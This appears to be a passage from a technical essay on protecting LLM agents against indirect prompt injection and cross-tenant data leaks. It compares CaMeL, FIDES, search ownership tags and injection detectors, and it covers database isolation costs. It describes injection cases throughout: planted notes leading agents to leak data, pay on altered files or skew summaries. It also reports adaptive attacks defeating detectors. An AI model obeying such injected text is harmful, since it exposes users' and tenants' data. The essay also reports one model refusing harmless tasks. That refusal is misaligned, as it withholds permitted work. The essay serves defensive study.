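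In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, although two injections had succeeded. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands explain both. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document, and the attacker had changed the document. CaMeL's designers do not claim to prevent this kind of attack. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

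Later reruns by other researchers confirm CaMeL's security but show that it completes far fewer tasks with its policies on. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 18 with each model. No attack succeeded in the 588 attack runs that finished with the policies on, but only 5 of 622 had succeeded with them off.

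On these figures, the policies halved the useful work to stop attacks that succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. That would not be worthwhile if real attacks were like the benchmark's, but many of the benchmark's attacks were easy to stop. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that no sensible plan for the user's task would include, so writing the plan first was enough to stop the attack.

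*AgentSys* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports that CaMeL let no attacks through but completed only 29.97 per cent of harmless tasks. CaMeL also used 6.09 million tokens, compared with 2.60 million for Progent and 2.37 million for DRIFT, two other defences. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of 41 defences required extra computing.

Newer models seem to lose less. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent passes work to specialised agents. They protected each agent with CaMeL but set no policies on data, so their results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

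| Model | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL | Harmless tasks done, undefended | Harmless tasks done, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

GPT-4.1 completed about half as many tasks under CaMeL as without it, while GPT-5.5 completed about a sixth fewer. Fable 5's figures are low because it often refused harmless tasks even when no injected instruction was present, possibly mistaking the benchmark for an attack. On the 45 tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues counted as free of refusals, Fable 5's completion rate fell from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent.

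In most of the lost tasks, the next step depended on something the agent had not yet read. If the manager asks the assistant to deal with this morning's complaints, one may call for a refund and another for a plumber. An ordinary agent reads each email before deciding what to do, but CaMeL's planning model has to write a program that covers every case before it has seen any of the emails.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) estimate that the 2025 designs reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it gives an undefended agent full credit for acting without permission, whereas real products often ask a person to approve each important action. They therefore count approvals too. An agent with flow rules needs approval only for actions that the rules cannot clear,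 so it may save the person overseeing it time even if it finishes fewer tasks alone.

### Attacks that remain possible

An injected instruction can still change what the reading model writes. If the manager asks for a summary of guests' emails, an instruction in one email could make the model leave out a complaint. The program runs as planned and sends the data only to the manager, so no policy blocks it, but the manager gets a false summary.

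CaMeL also depends on people to write sensible policies and keep them up to date. When a policy doesn't settle a case, the user must decide, and Willison warns that users who are asked too often start to approve everything. Some rules are also hard to write as policies. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to require an agent to close every incident ticket it opens. Their extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs and sends a faulty plan back to the planning model for repair.

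Keeping the labels correct is difficult. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could lose track of a secret when the secret determined which part of a program did not run. The interpreter could also treat untrusted text as trusted when that text was placed inside a longer piece of text. CaMeL retries failed programs, and each failure can reveal a little about the data that caused it. These are ordinary programming faults, like those PostgreSQL's developers have had to fix in row-level security.

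Garby and colleagues responded by designing a small programming language and using the proof checker Lean to prove that its interpreter tracks labels correctly. An agent they built in it completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay according to a file that the attacker controlled, and labels cannot distinguish a genuine invoice from a false one in the same file. The agent's planning model had also used an option to declare in advance that it would trust certain data. Without that option the attack failed, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks, 30 instead of 36 with one model and 26 instead of 31 with another.

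Protecting each agent separately may also leave a gap between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that text one agent handled as untrusted data could reach the next agent as part of its instructions. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their tests used this gap. They closed it by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeping the labels attached. No attack then succeeded, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2 to 66.0 per cent.

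### FIDES and the rules on where data may go

Microsoft researchers developed a related design, FIDES, also in 2025. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each value, a set of people who may read it and a set of people who could have influenced it. When the agent combines values x and y into z, the labels combine as follows:

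**readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)**

**writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)**

Suppose there are two hotels, the Alder and the Birch. Each hotel's receptionist may read only that hotel's bookings, and the manager may read both. If the assistant compares the two hotels' bookings, only the manager may read the result, because no one else may read both sets of bookings. Anyone who could have written to either hotel's records may have influenced the result.

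A rule for the email tool can then require that every recipient is in the set of readers. If R is the set of recipients and d is the message, the tool may run only if

**R ⊆ readers(d)**

The manager can receive the comparison, but the Alder's receptionist and a stranger whose address appears in a guest's note cannot. A row filter cannot make this distinction because it acts only when the manager's assistant reads the bookings. The rule on readers does not stop a note from influencing the assistant, but it limits who can receive the data as a result. To address a different harm, a second rule can forbid important actions, such as payments, if untrusted text influenced the decision to take them.

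FIDES also differs from CaMeL in planning one step at a time, so it can use the results of earlier steps. To keep untrusted text away from the planning model, it stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can open the variable, but the untrusted label then applies to the rest of the conversation and may rule out later actions. The planning model can also query an isolated model about the text, with limits on the form of the answer. For example, the answer to whether a guest wants a late checkout can be limited to yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room for an instruction.

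Costa and colleagues prove that the labels prevent direct flows of confidential data, but the labels do not prevent every inference from the agent's behaviour. If the assistant emails the laundry only on days when the Birch is full, the laundry can work out which days those are without receiving any of the Birch's records. To prevent such inferences, the system would have to forbid almost any outward action after the agent had read something confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Lampson had similarly concluded that total isolation was too restrictive.

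The guarantee covers only the outputs that the rules check. In their tests, Costa and colleagues checked tool calls and treated replies to the user as harmless. That is reasonable when the user is allowed to read everything the agent can. But if the booking company's assistant ran under the shared service account, it could read the Birch's guest list and show it to the Alder's receptionist in a reply. To prevent this, the company would need to check replies too, or use a filter or a narrower credential to keep the list from the assistant.

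On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its rules off. None succeeded against either once the rules were on. Costa and colleagues inspected the successes by hand and excluded several that the benchmark had misjudged. The rules alone were therefore enough to stop these attacks, and FIDES's variables mattered mainly for how much work the agent could still do.

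| Harmless tasks done with GPT-4o | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules on | FIDES, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The ordinary agent did badly with the rules on because once it read any untrusted text, the rules blocked many of its later actions. FIDES could postpone or avoid reading such text. FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

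Kolluri and colleagues improved on these results in 2026 by telling the planning model the rules so that it could account for them in its plans. Their agent completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without human approval, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. It can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, the person can approve the email once instead of each job separately, but may then overlook an instruction the attacker has added.

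CaMeL and FIDES can differ greatly in token use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen and reported a token overhead of 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version. The FIDES version called its planning model at every step with the whole history, while the CaMeL version planned once.

### Ownership tags in document search

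Flow rules depend on someone labeling the data correctly. The best time to label documents is when they enter the system, as Arceo and Narsing (2026) propose in *Securing the Agent*. They work at Red Hat and tested the idea in OGX, an open-source system for running agents.

Agents often search documents by meaning. The service cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and gives the model the closest passages. None of this takes ownership into account. If a receptionist at the Alder asks whether guests may bring dogs, the best match in a shared collection might come from the Birch's handbook. Arceo and Narsing state the missing condition as

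**results = {d : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}**

where q is the question, d a passage, θ the minimum relevance, u the user and P the access policy. An ordinary search applies only the condition on relevance.

Their design enforces the policy in three steps:

1. When a document arrives, the server tags it with its owner, and every passage cut from it inherits the tag.
2. Before a search, the server checks that the user may search this collection.
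3. After the search, the server removes any passage whose tag does not match the user's permissions, and gives the rest to the model.

Arceo and Narsing tested access checks on 300 artificial documents that belonged to three tenants. Without the checks, 98 to 100 per cent of the searches aimed at another tenant's data returned some of it, while none did with the checks on. Of 90 searches that contained injected instructions, 72 returned another tenant's data without the checks when the client program controlled the agent, and 56 did when the server controlled it. None did with the checks on, whichever program controlled the agent.

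As in the trials of the narrower lookup tool, the zeros follow from a fixed rule, so the wording of a question has no effect on them. But they do depend on the rule's inputs being correct. Arceo and Narsing assume that the login service identifies the tenant correctly and that nobody changes the tags afterwards, and their tests used a mock login. The checks worked just as well when the client program called them, but an attacker who controlled that program could skip them.

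The access checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search, most of it spent confirming the user's identity. The model's response took several seconds, so a user would hardly notice the added delay.

The tags do not protect the Alder from its own guests. If a guest puts a malicious note in the Alder's records, the note belongs to the Alder, so it passes every check and reaches the model. The checks keep the Birch's documents out of the answer, but a flow rule is still needed to stop the assistant from emailing the Alder's documents to the guest.

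### Filtering after the search

When the server filters passages after the search, no forbidden passage gets through, but the search may already have missed the ones the user needed. A search engine returns a limited number of matches, perhaps the closest 25, and the server keeps the best five that the user may see. If three hotels have similar handbooks of equal length, about eight of the 25 matches will come from the Alder's. With 1,000 such hotels, the average falls to 0.025, and about 39 searches in 40 will find nothing from the Alder, even if its handbook answers the question, because other hotels' handbooks have filled the list.

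Arceo and Narsing measured this loss of relevant results with sqlite-vec, a small search engine that could not apply the ownership condition during the search. They fetched five times as many passages as they needed, then filtered them by ownership. In a collection of 100 passages, the top five results after filtering included all the relevant ones. The share of relevant passages included fell to 10% with 1,000 passages, 1% with 10,000 and 0.2% with 50,000.

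Each of these figures equals 100 divided by the number of passages. This pattern probably comes from the artificial data, since real documents are unlikely to follow such a neat rule. The cause of the decline applies elsewhere, but the exact rate may not.

As with silently filtered rows, the assistant may give a wrong answer, such as telling the receptionist that the Alder has no rule on dogs. Fetching more passages helps for a while, but the number must grow as other hotels join the service.

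A better solution is to apply the ownership condition during the search, so that other hotels' passages never take up places in the list. Arceo and Narsing recommend this for production and name pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus as engines that support it. They state that such engines still find all relevant passages at every size they tested, but give detailed figures only for sqlite-vec. The hotels' passages still share one index, so a mistake in the condition could expose all of them.

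The structural alternative is a separate index for each hotel. A search of the Alder's index can't return the Birch's passages, however badly someone writes the query, and the number of other hotels doesn't affect the results. Arceo and Narsing compared the two arrangements in a small test with artificial passages that were very similar across tenants.

| Arrangement | Relevant passages found | Returned passages that were relevant | Mean reciprocal rank |
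|---|---|---|---|
| Shared index, no filter | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| Shared index, filtered after the search | 1.000 | 0.433 | 1.000 |
| Index per tenant | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |

The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so a score of 1 means that a relevant passage always came first. Both ways of separating tenants, the filter and the separate indexes, scored 1 in this small collection, so they were equally good at finding the right passage. The filtered index's higher precision is probably due to its returning fewer passages. One relevant passage in a list of five gives a precision of 0.200, and removing other tenants' passages shortens the list without improving what is left.

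The test did not include a large collection, where separate indexes should have the greatest advantage over filtering after the search. It also assumed that the service opened the right index. A master credential for all the indexes would undo the separation, as it would with separate databases.

### Software that looks for injected text

Many companies sell another type of filter, a detector that reads incoming text and estimates whether it contains an injection. The detector is itself a model trained on examples. Its output depends on the guest's wording, unlike a row filter, which applies a fixed rule whatever the guest writes.

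*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The defences included detectors, special prompts and extra training, and most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The attackers got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. They got past three of the four detectors at that rate, and the fourth 71 per cent of the time. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while human attackers between them succeeded in all.

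These attackers had advantages that a hotel guest would lack. They had plenty of computing power and could try repeatedly, and the automated ones could see the detector's score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against casual attacks. The booking company could reasonably use one to catch crude notes and warn staff of attempted attacks, as long as the separation between hotels does not depend on the detector.

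A faulty row filter is also easier to repair than a faulty detector. If a policy omits a table, a developer can add the table and test that the rule now applies to every row. A developer can train a detector to recognise a note it missed, but David C warns that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

### Short tests and long-lived credentials

AgentDojo describes the attacks and defences it tested as relatively simple, and some models now resist the attacks. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, though the researchers caution that this does not make it immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts and all 13 models proved vulnerable. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent, but the attackers could see the whole conversation,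 which a guest normally cannot.

Even the lowest of these rates matters if an agent stays in service for long. AgentDojo tests one task at a time, while a hotel's assistant may use the same credential for months and read new notes every day. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who left one note a day would have an 84 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a year. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from failures and the hotel can notice them, and a single-task success rate doesn't measure these effects or the cumulative risk.

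The scores also do not measure how many tenants a failure would expose. AgentDojo gives the agent one user's simulated accounts and records whether the attacker achieved a particular goal. A system that leaked one hotel's guest list would get the same score as one that leaked a thousand hotels' lists. The tests also did not include old permissions that an administrator had forgotten to remove, or pooled connections that still carried another customer's settings.

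Arceo and Narsing's test is the closest to the booking company's situation, but its three tenants had clearly separate documents. Real ownership can be less clear. In the hotel system, for example, a booking at one hotel could point to a guest record that another hotel had created. If someone gives that record the wrong tag, the access checks will apply the wrong tag every time. Arceo and Narsing report that companies in finance, insurance and telecommunications use OGX in production, but their measurements used artificial data, and they do not report how often real documents carry the wrong tag.

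## What each arrangement costs, and how much one failure exposes

A filter adds work to every query. Baig and colleagues measured this extra work on the hotel-management system they studied, using a read-only copy of its database that was also serving ordinary users. The load on the copy kept changing, so they alternated between competing versions of a query. In an earlier test, they had timed each version in a single block and ranked two of them wrongly. The ratios between versions are therefore more reliable than the times themselves.

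### Filtering for several hotels at once

When a row policy matches a single hotel, an index on the hotel column lets the database find that hotel's bookings directly. A manager with several hotels needs a condition that checks whether a row's hotel is in a list.

Baig and colleagues wanted to keep this list in the database session so that the code for each query would not have to supply it. One method passes each row's hotel to a function that searches the list. But the index is organized by hotel, not by the function's result, so the database scans the whole index instead of going straight to the matching entries. Another method turns the list into a small temporary table with one row per hotel and joins it to the bookings, so the database can look up each hotel in the index.

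| Method, for three hotels | Median time |
|---|---|
| Function that searches a list in JSON, a common text format | 5,781 ms |
| Function that searches a list separated by commas | 1,330 ms |
| Join with a small table of hotels | 101 ms |
| Hotels written directly into the query | 81 ms |

All four gave the same result, but the slowest took 57 times as long as the join. Listing the hotels in the query was slightly faster than the join, but application code has to assemble the list each time.

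The join is fast only if the hotel column is indexed. About a fifth of the tables the agent's tools could read had no such index, so the database read the whole table whichever method it used. One older table stored its hotel numbers as text, and comparing them with ordinary numbers forced a conversion that also kept the database from using the index properly.

PostgreSQL can have similar trouble. *Compliance in Databases* (2026) notes that PostgreSQL cannot optimise a policy and a query together when the policy is inside a function that runs with its owner's rights. Long lists of policies also slow queries down. *Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies* (2025) reports that choosing conditions that can use an index reduces this slowdown, and that in PostgreSQL it helped most with the largest number of policies.

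Two practitioners disagree about ordinary row-level security, and neither gives measurements. andrewlngdn considers its overhead usually negligible, though it can build up with complex policies or at scale. In *Multi-tenant database systems*, a talk based on about ten years of running PostgreSQL, Ducroquet says it seems like a good idea for separating tenants but isn't, partly because developers end up having to mark everything as leakproof.

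### The jump between ten hotels and fifteen

The production system uses an application module that writes the hotels into each query as a condition. For three hotels, its queries took 452 milliseconds, compared with 65 for the hotel condition alone. The module adds two more conditions, one to leave out bookings that staff have deleted and one to leave out hotels that no longer use the service. When Baig and colleagues measured each, the condition for deleted bookings accounted for 91 per cent of the extra time, though they had blamed the other because it looked more complicated. Deleted bookings stay in the table with a mark on them, and the hotel index doesn't include the mark, so the database has to fetch each booking to check.

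A query took about 1.1 seconds with ten hotels and 10 seconds with fifteen. Somewhere between the two, the planner switched from the hotel index to the one on the deletion mark, so the query went through far more rows. After that the time hardly changed, reaching 10.8 seconds with thirty hotels. The join kept using the hotel index and took only 1.5 seconds with twenty.

Filtered views are the stronger of the two places to enforce the filter, and the join suits them, so on this system the safer design would also be faster. An index that covered both the hotel and the deletion mark would probably remove most of the extra time and the jump as well. Baig and colleagues could not add one to a read-only copy, so they have not tested this. If it is right, much of the extra time that seems to come from isolation is due to the missing index.

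Opening a connection and setting its list of hotels added another large delay. It took 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. The test connected to a remote server through a virtual private network, so an application close to its database would wait much less. The production system opens a new connection for every request so that no user inherits the previous user's hotels. Baig and colleagues now suggest reusing connections and resetting the list each time, but a missed reset would leak data without raising an error.

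Giving each hotel its own database and login would make reusing connections much safer, but each hotel would then need its own connection pool. With four connections per hotel, a service with 500 hotels would keep 2,000 open, most of them idle.

### Records that more than one hotel uses

Baig and colleagues also audited the relationships between tables, such as the link from a booking to the guest who made it. About two fifths of the relationships crossed from one hotel to another at least once. The worst crossed in 15.72 per cent of rows, while another from the same table crossed in only 0.0014 per cent, so a developer could not have guessed the risk from the table's name.

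The worst relationship linked bookings to a guest registry that the hotels share, so a booking at the Alder can point to a record from the Birch. Every such record that Baig and colleagues inspected contained a name and a telephone number.

If the system filtered only the bookings table and the Alder's assistant fetched 10,000 bookings with their guests' details, about 1,570 of the guest records would belong to other hotels. An early version of the system's log recorded only the main table in each query, so it would not have shown this leak. The current module prevents the leak by applying a condition to every joined table, but the receptionist may then get a booking without the guest's name. A filter also cannot determine whether a returning guest's record belongs to one hotel or both.

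With separate databases, the company has to make the same decision earlier. A booking in the Alder's database cannot point directly to a row in the Birch's, so the company must either copy the guest's record or keep it in a store that both hotels use. If it copies the record, it must apply any new telephone number or deletion request to every copy. A shared store needs its own filter.

The messaging company Slack faced this choice when it let two companies share a channel. It had assigned each customer's workspace to one of many database servers, and its code only worked if everything a user could see was on that workspace's server. In *How Slack Built Shared Channels*, Slack explains that it considered storing a copy of the channel for each company, but rejected this because users were sending over a billion messages a week and the copies might not match. It kept one copy, on the server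 of the company that started the channel, and changed its messaging, database and programming interfaces to fetch data from other companies' servers. It also had to write new rules on who could see whose profile. According to CNCF's *How Slack leverages Vitess to keep pace with ever-growing storage needs*, dividing data by workspace was no longer the best fit once customers worked across workspaces.

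Some rows in the hotel system had no hotel recorded as their owner, including more than three quarters of the rows in one busy table. The filter hides these rows from everyone, which is safe but can make totals badly wrong. A company splitting the data into separate databases would not know where to put them.

### A schema or database for each tenant

*MTBase* (2017) gives cost as the main reason that services put tenants in shared tables. Much of the cost of separating them comes from having many copies of everything. If the booking company has 500 hotels with a schema each, adding one column means changing 500 schemas. At 20 seconds each, one after another, the changes would take almost three hours, during which the application would have to work with both the old and new layouts.

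Arkency's *People's experiences with approaches to multitenancy* quotes an original developer of Apartment, a library that gives each tenant its own schema. The developer never had to worry about one customer seeing another's data, but changes to the tables became slow, expensive and prone to errors. The company behind the library eventually abandoned the approach.

Ducroquet describes a production server with 239,579 tables and 965,942 indexes. A service with 500 tenants would have that many tables if each tenant had about 480. PostgreSQL keeps a catalogue of all tables and columns, which AWS warns can grow to tens of gigabytes when each tenant has a schema. Ducroquet adds that backup tools must handle huge numbers of small files, and that the usual monitoring tools do not show schemas separately. Giving each tenant a database avoids some of these problems but makes connections much harder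 to reuse. PostgreSQL must also start a cleaning process for each database, which uses processor time even when little has changed. Ducroquet still thinks a mix of schemas and databases works quite well.

Giving each tenant its own database can work on a very large scale. Atlassian's Jira software, which companies use to track work, has about four million databases on some 3,000 PostgreSQL servers, according to *How would you migrate a database, without your users noticing?*. Atlassian moves about a thousand databases a day to balance the load. Each database consists of about 5,000 files, and one group of servers can hold 4,000 databases, or 20 million files. When Atlassian tried to convert its servers to a different type, a new server took so long to go through the files that it failed to start. Atlassian had to move most of the databases elsewhere before each conversion and refill the servers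 afterwards, at a peak rate of nearly 90,000 moves a day.

Atlassian says it chose this design for isolation, scale and control. Another Atlassian article, *How we unlocked performance at scale with Jira platform*, says Jira inherited the single-tenant database from software that customers ran on their own servers, and that the design is unsuitable for the cloud. Both accounts may be true if Atlassian kept the old design and later found new reasons to value it.

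### A database per customer that 37signals abandoned

The software company 37signals planned to give each customer of Fizzy, its app for organising work on cards, a separate SQLite database, stored as its own file. It dropped the plan in November 2025, two days before the intended launch. In 37signals' *Behind the Fizzy Infrastructure*, the programmer Kevin McConnell describes how separate databases complicated features that should have been easy. A person could belong to several customers' accounts, so the login details could not be kept in any one customer's database. When the team decided that a user should have the same profile picture everywhere, the picture was in a database that might be on another machine.

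This is only partly evidence against separate databases. The team also wanted copies of the data on several continents, with automatic recovery if a machine failed. Those were the unsolved problems, and existing tools did not handle them well for SQLite. The early version had worked reliably for staff and invited testers. In 37signals' *Rails Multi-Tenancy*, Mike Dalessio, who spent about six months on the separation, says the company could have launched with separate databases on a single machine.

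The team took a week to undo the plan and learned how much the code had relied on separation. A query for all the boards had been correct when the database held only one customer's boards, but in the pooled database it would have returned every customer's boards. The programmers had to find each such query and add a filter for the customer's account.

Dalessio also describes a leak that separate databases do not prevent. Rails, the framework 37signals uses, saves finished pieces of web pages and labels them by record number. If the Alder and the Birch each have a booking numbered 1, the Birch's booking could appear on the Alder's screen without anyone querying the Birch's database. Dalessio's software adds the tenant's name to the label. It also raises an error if a program tries to save one tenant's record while connected to another tenant's database.

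Separation can be cheap when tenants share little. Intertwingly's *Shared-Nothing Multi-Tenancy with SQLite, TurboCable, and Navigator* (2025) describes software for dance competitions that runs more than 350 events, each with its own SQLite database and application process. The service costs around $100 a month, or less than 30 cents per event. Hotels that share guests and managers would be harder to separate than dance competitions.

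### A database for each agent

Some platforms now routinely create databases for agents. Databricks (2026) reports 12 million database launches a day, or about 139 a second, though the figure doesn't show how many belong to different customers. On Cloudflare, each piece of code that an agent writes can have its own SQLite database, and a supervising program can log and limit what the code does.

Agents that try several solutions also use branches, which are copies of a database that can change independently while sharing unchanged data. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) found that existing systems struggle with the hundreds or thousands of short-lived branches an agent may create. Many systems took seconds or minutes to create a branch, and none could query efficiently across branches. One service, Neon, runs separate computing resources for each branch and needed 43 times more storage in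 tests with many changes to table layouts. *BranchBench* (2026) found that even one agent working on a single task could reach the limits of current designs.

A branch protects the original data from an agent's changes, but the agent can still read everything in the branch. If all three hotels share a bookings table, a branch of that database contains the bookings of all three. To keep the agent from reading the Birch's bookings, the company would have to create the agent's database from the Alder's data alone.

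### Average and worst-case exposure

Separation limits how much one failure can expose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has 500 tenants behind one shared filter, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing completely. A failure exposes all 500 tenants, so the average is 0.01 × 500 = 5 tenants a year. If each tenant instead has its own store, with the same yearly chance of failing independently of the others, the average is still 500 × 0.01 = 5, but each failure exposes only one tenant.

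The pattern of failures is very different. With N stores that each fail with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

**1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%**

The company with separate stores should expect a breach almost every year, usually of a few tenants. It would have 15 or more tenants breached in only about one year in 5,000, and the chance of all 500 being breached in the same year is negligible (0.01⁵⁰⁰). The company with the shared filter should expect a breach in only one year in 100, but that breach would expose all 500 tenants.

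| Arrangement | Average tenants exposed per year | Chance of any exposure in a year | Chance of total loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared filter | 5 | 1% | 1% |
| Ten stores of 50 tenants | 5 | 9.6% | Negligible |
| 500 separate stores | 5 | 99.3% | Negligible |
| 500 separate stores and a master credential | About 6 | 99.3% | 0.2% |

Which arrangement is better depends on how the harm grows with the number of tenants exposed. If every incident costs £20,000 to investigate, plus £1,000 for each tenant exposed, the shared filter costs an average of £5,200 a year and the separate stores cost £105,000. The separate stores would match the filter's cost if each had about a 0.05 per cent annual chance of failure. Each store's chance could well be lower than the filter's, because a forgotten condition exposes nobody else when the store holds only one tenant's rows. These figures exclude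 the possibility that losing all 500 tenants' data could close the company, which is the main reason to pay for separation.

The stores are unlikely to be fully independent because they all run the same software. If a tenth of each store's 1 per cent risk came from a flaw that exposed every store at once, the chance of total loss would be 0.1 per cent a year, though the average would still be 5.

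A master credential also makes total loss possible again. If the company keeps one key to all 500 stores, and a thief has a 0.2 per cent chance of getting it each year, the company would lose everything once in 500 years on average. CosmosEscape revealed such a key in a real service. A company may create one unintentionally, because any system that changes tables or makes backups across 500 databases needs access to all of them. During a conversion, Atlassian could lock every user out of up to 4,000 tenants' databases. This made the process safer but required authority over all of those databases.

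Suppose each of the 500 tenants has an assistant, and each assistant has a 1 per cent chance per year of being compromised by a stranger's text. If each assistant can reach only its own tenant's data, the average exposure is again 5 tenants a year. But if all the assistants share one service account, compromising any one of them can expose all 500 tenants. At least one assistant will fail in 99.3 per cent of years, so the average exposure rises to about 497 tenants a year. This assumes that the attacker can get all the data out before anyone notices. Limits on results and good monitoring would make that harder.
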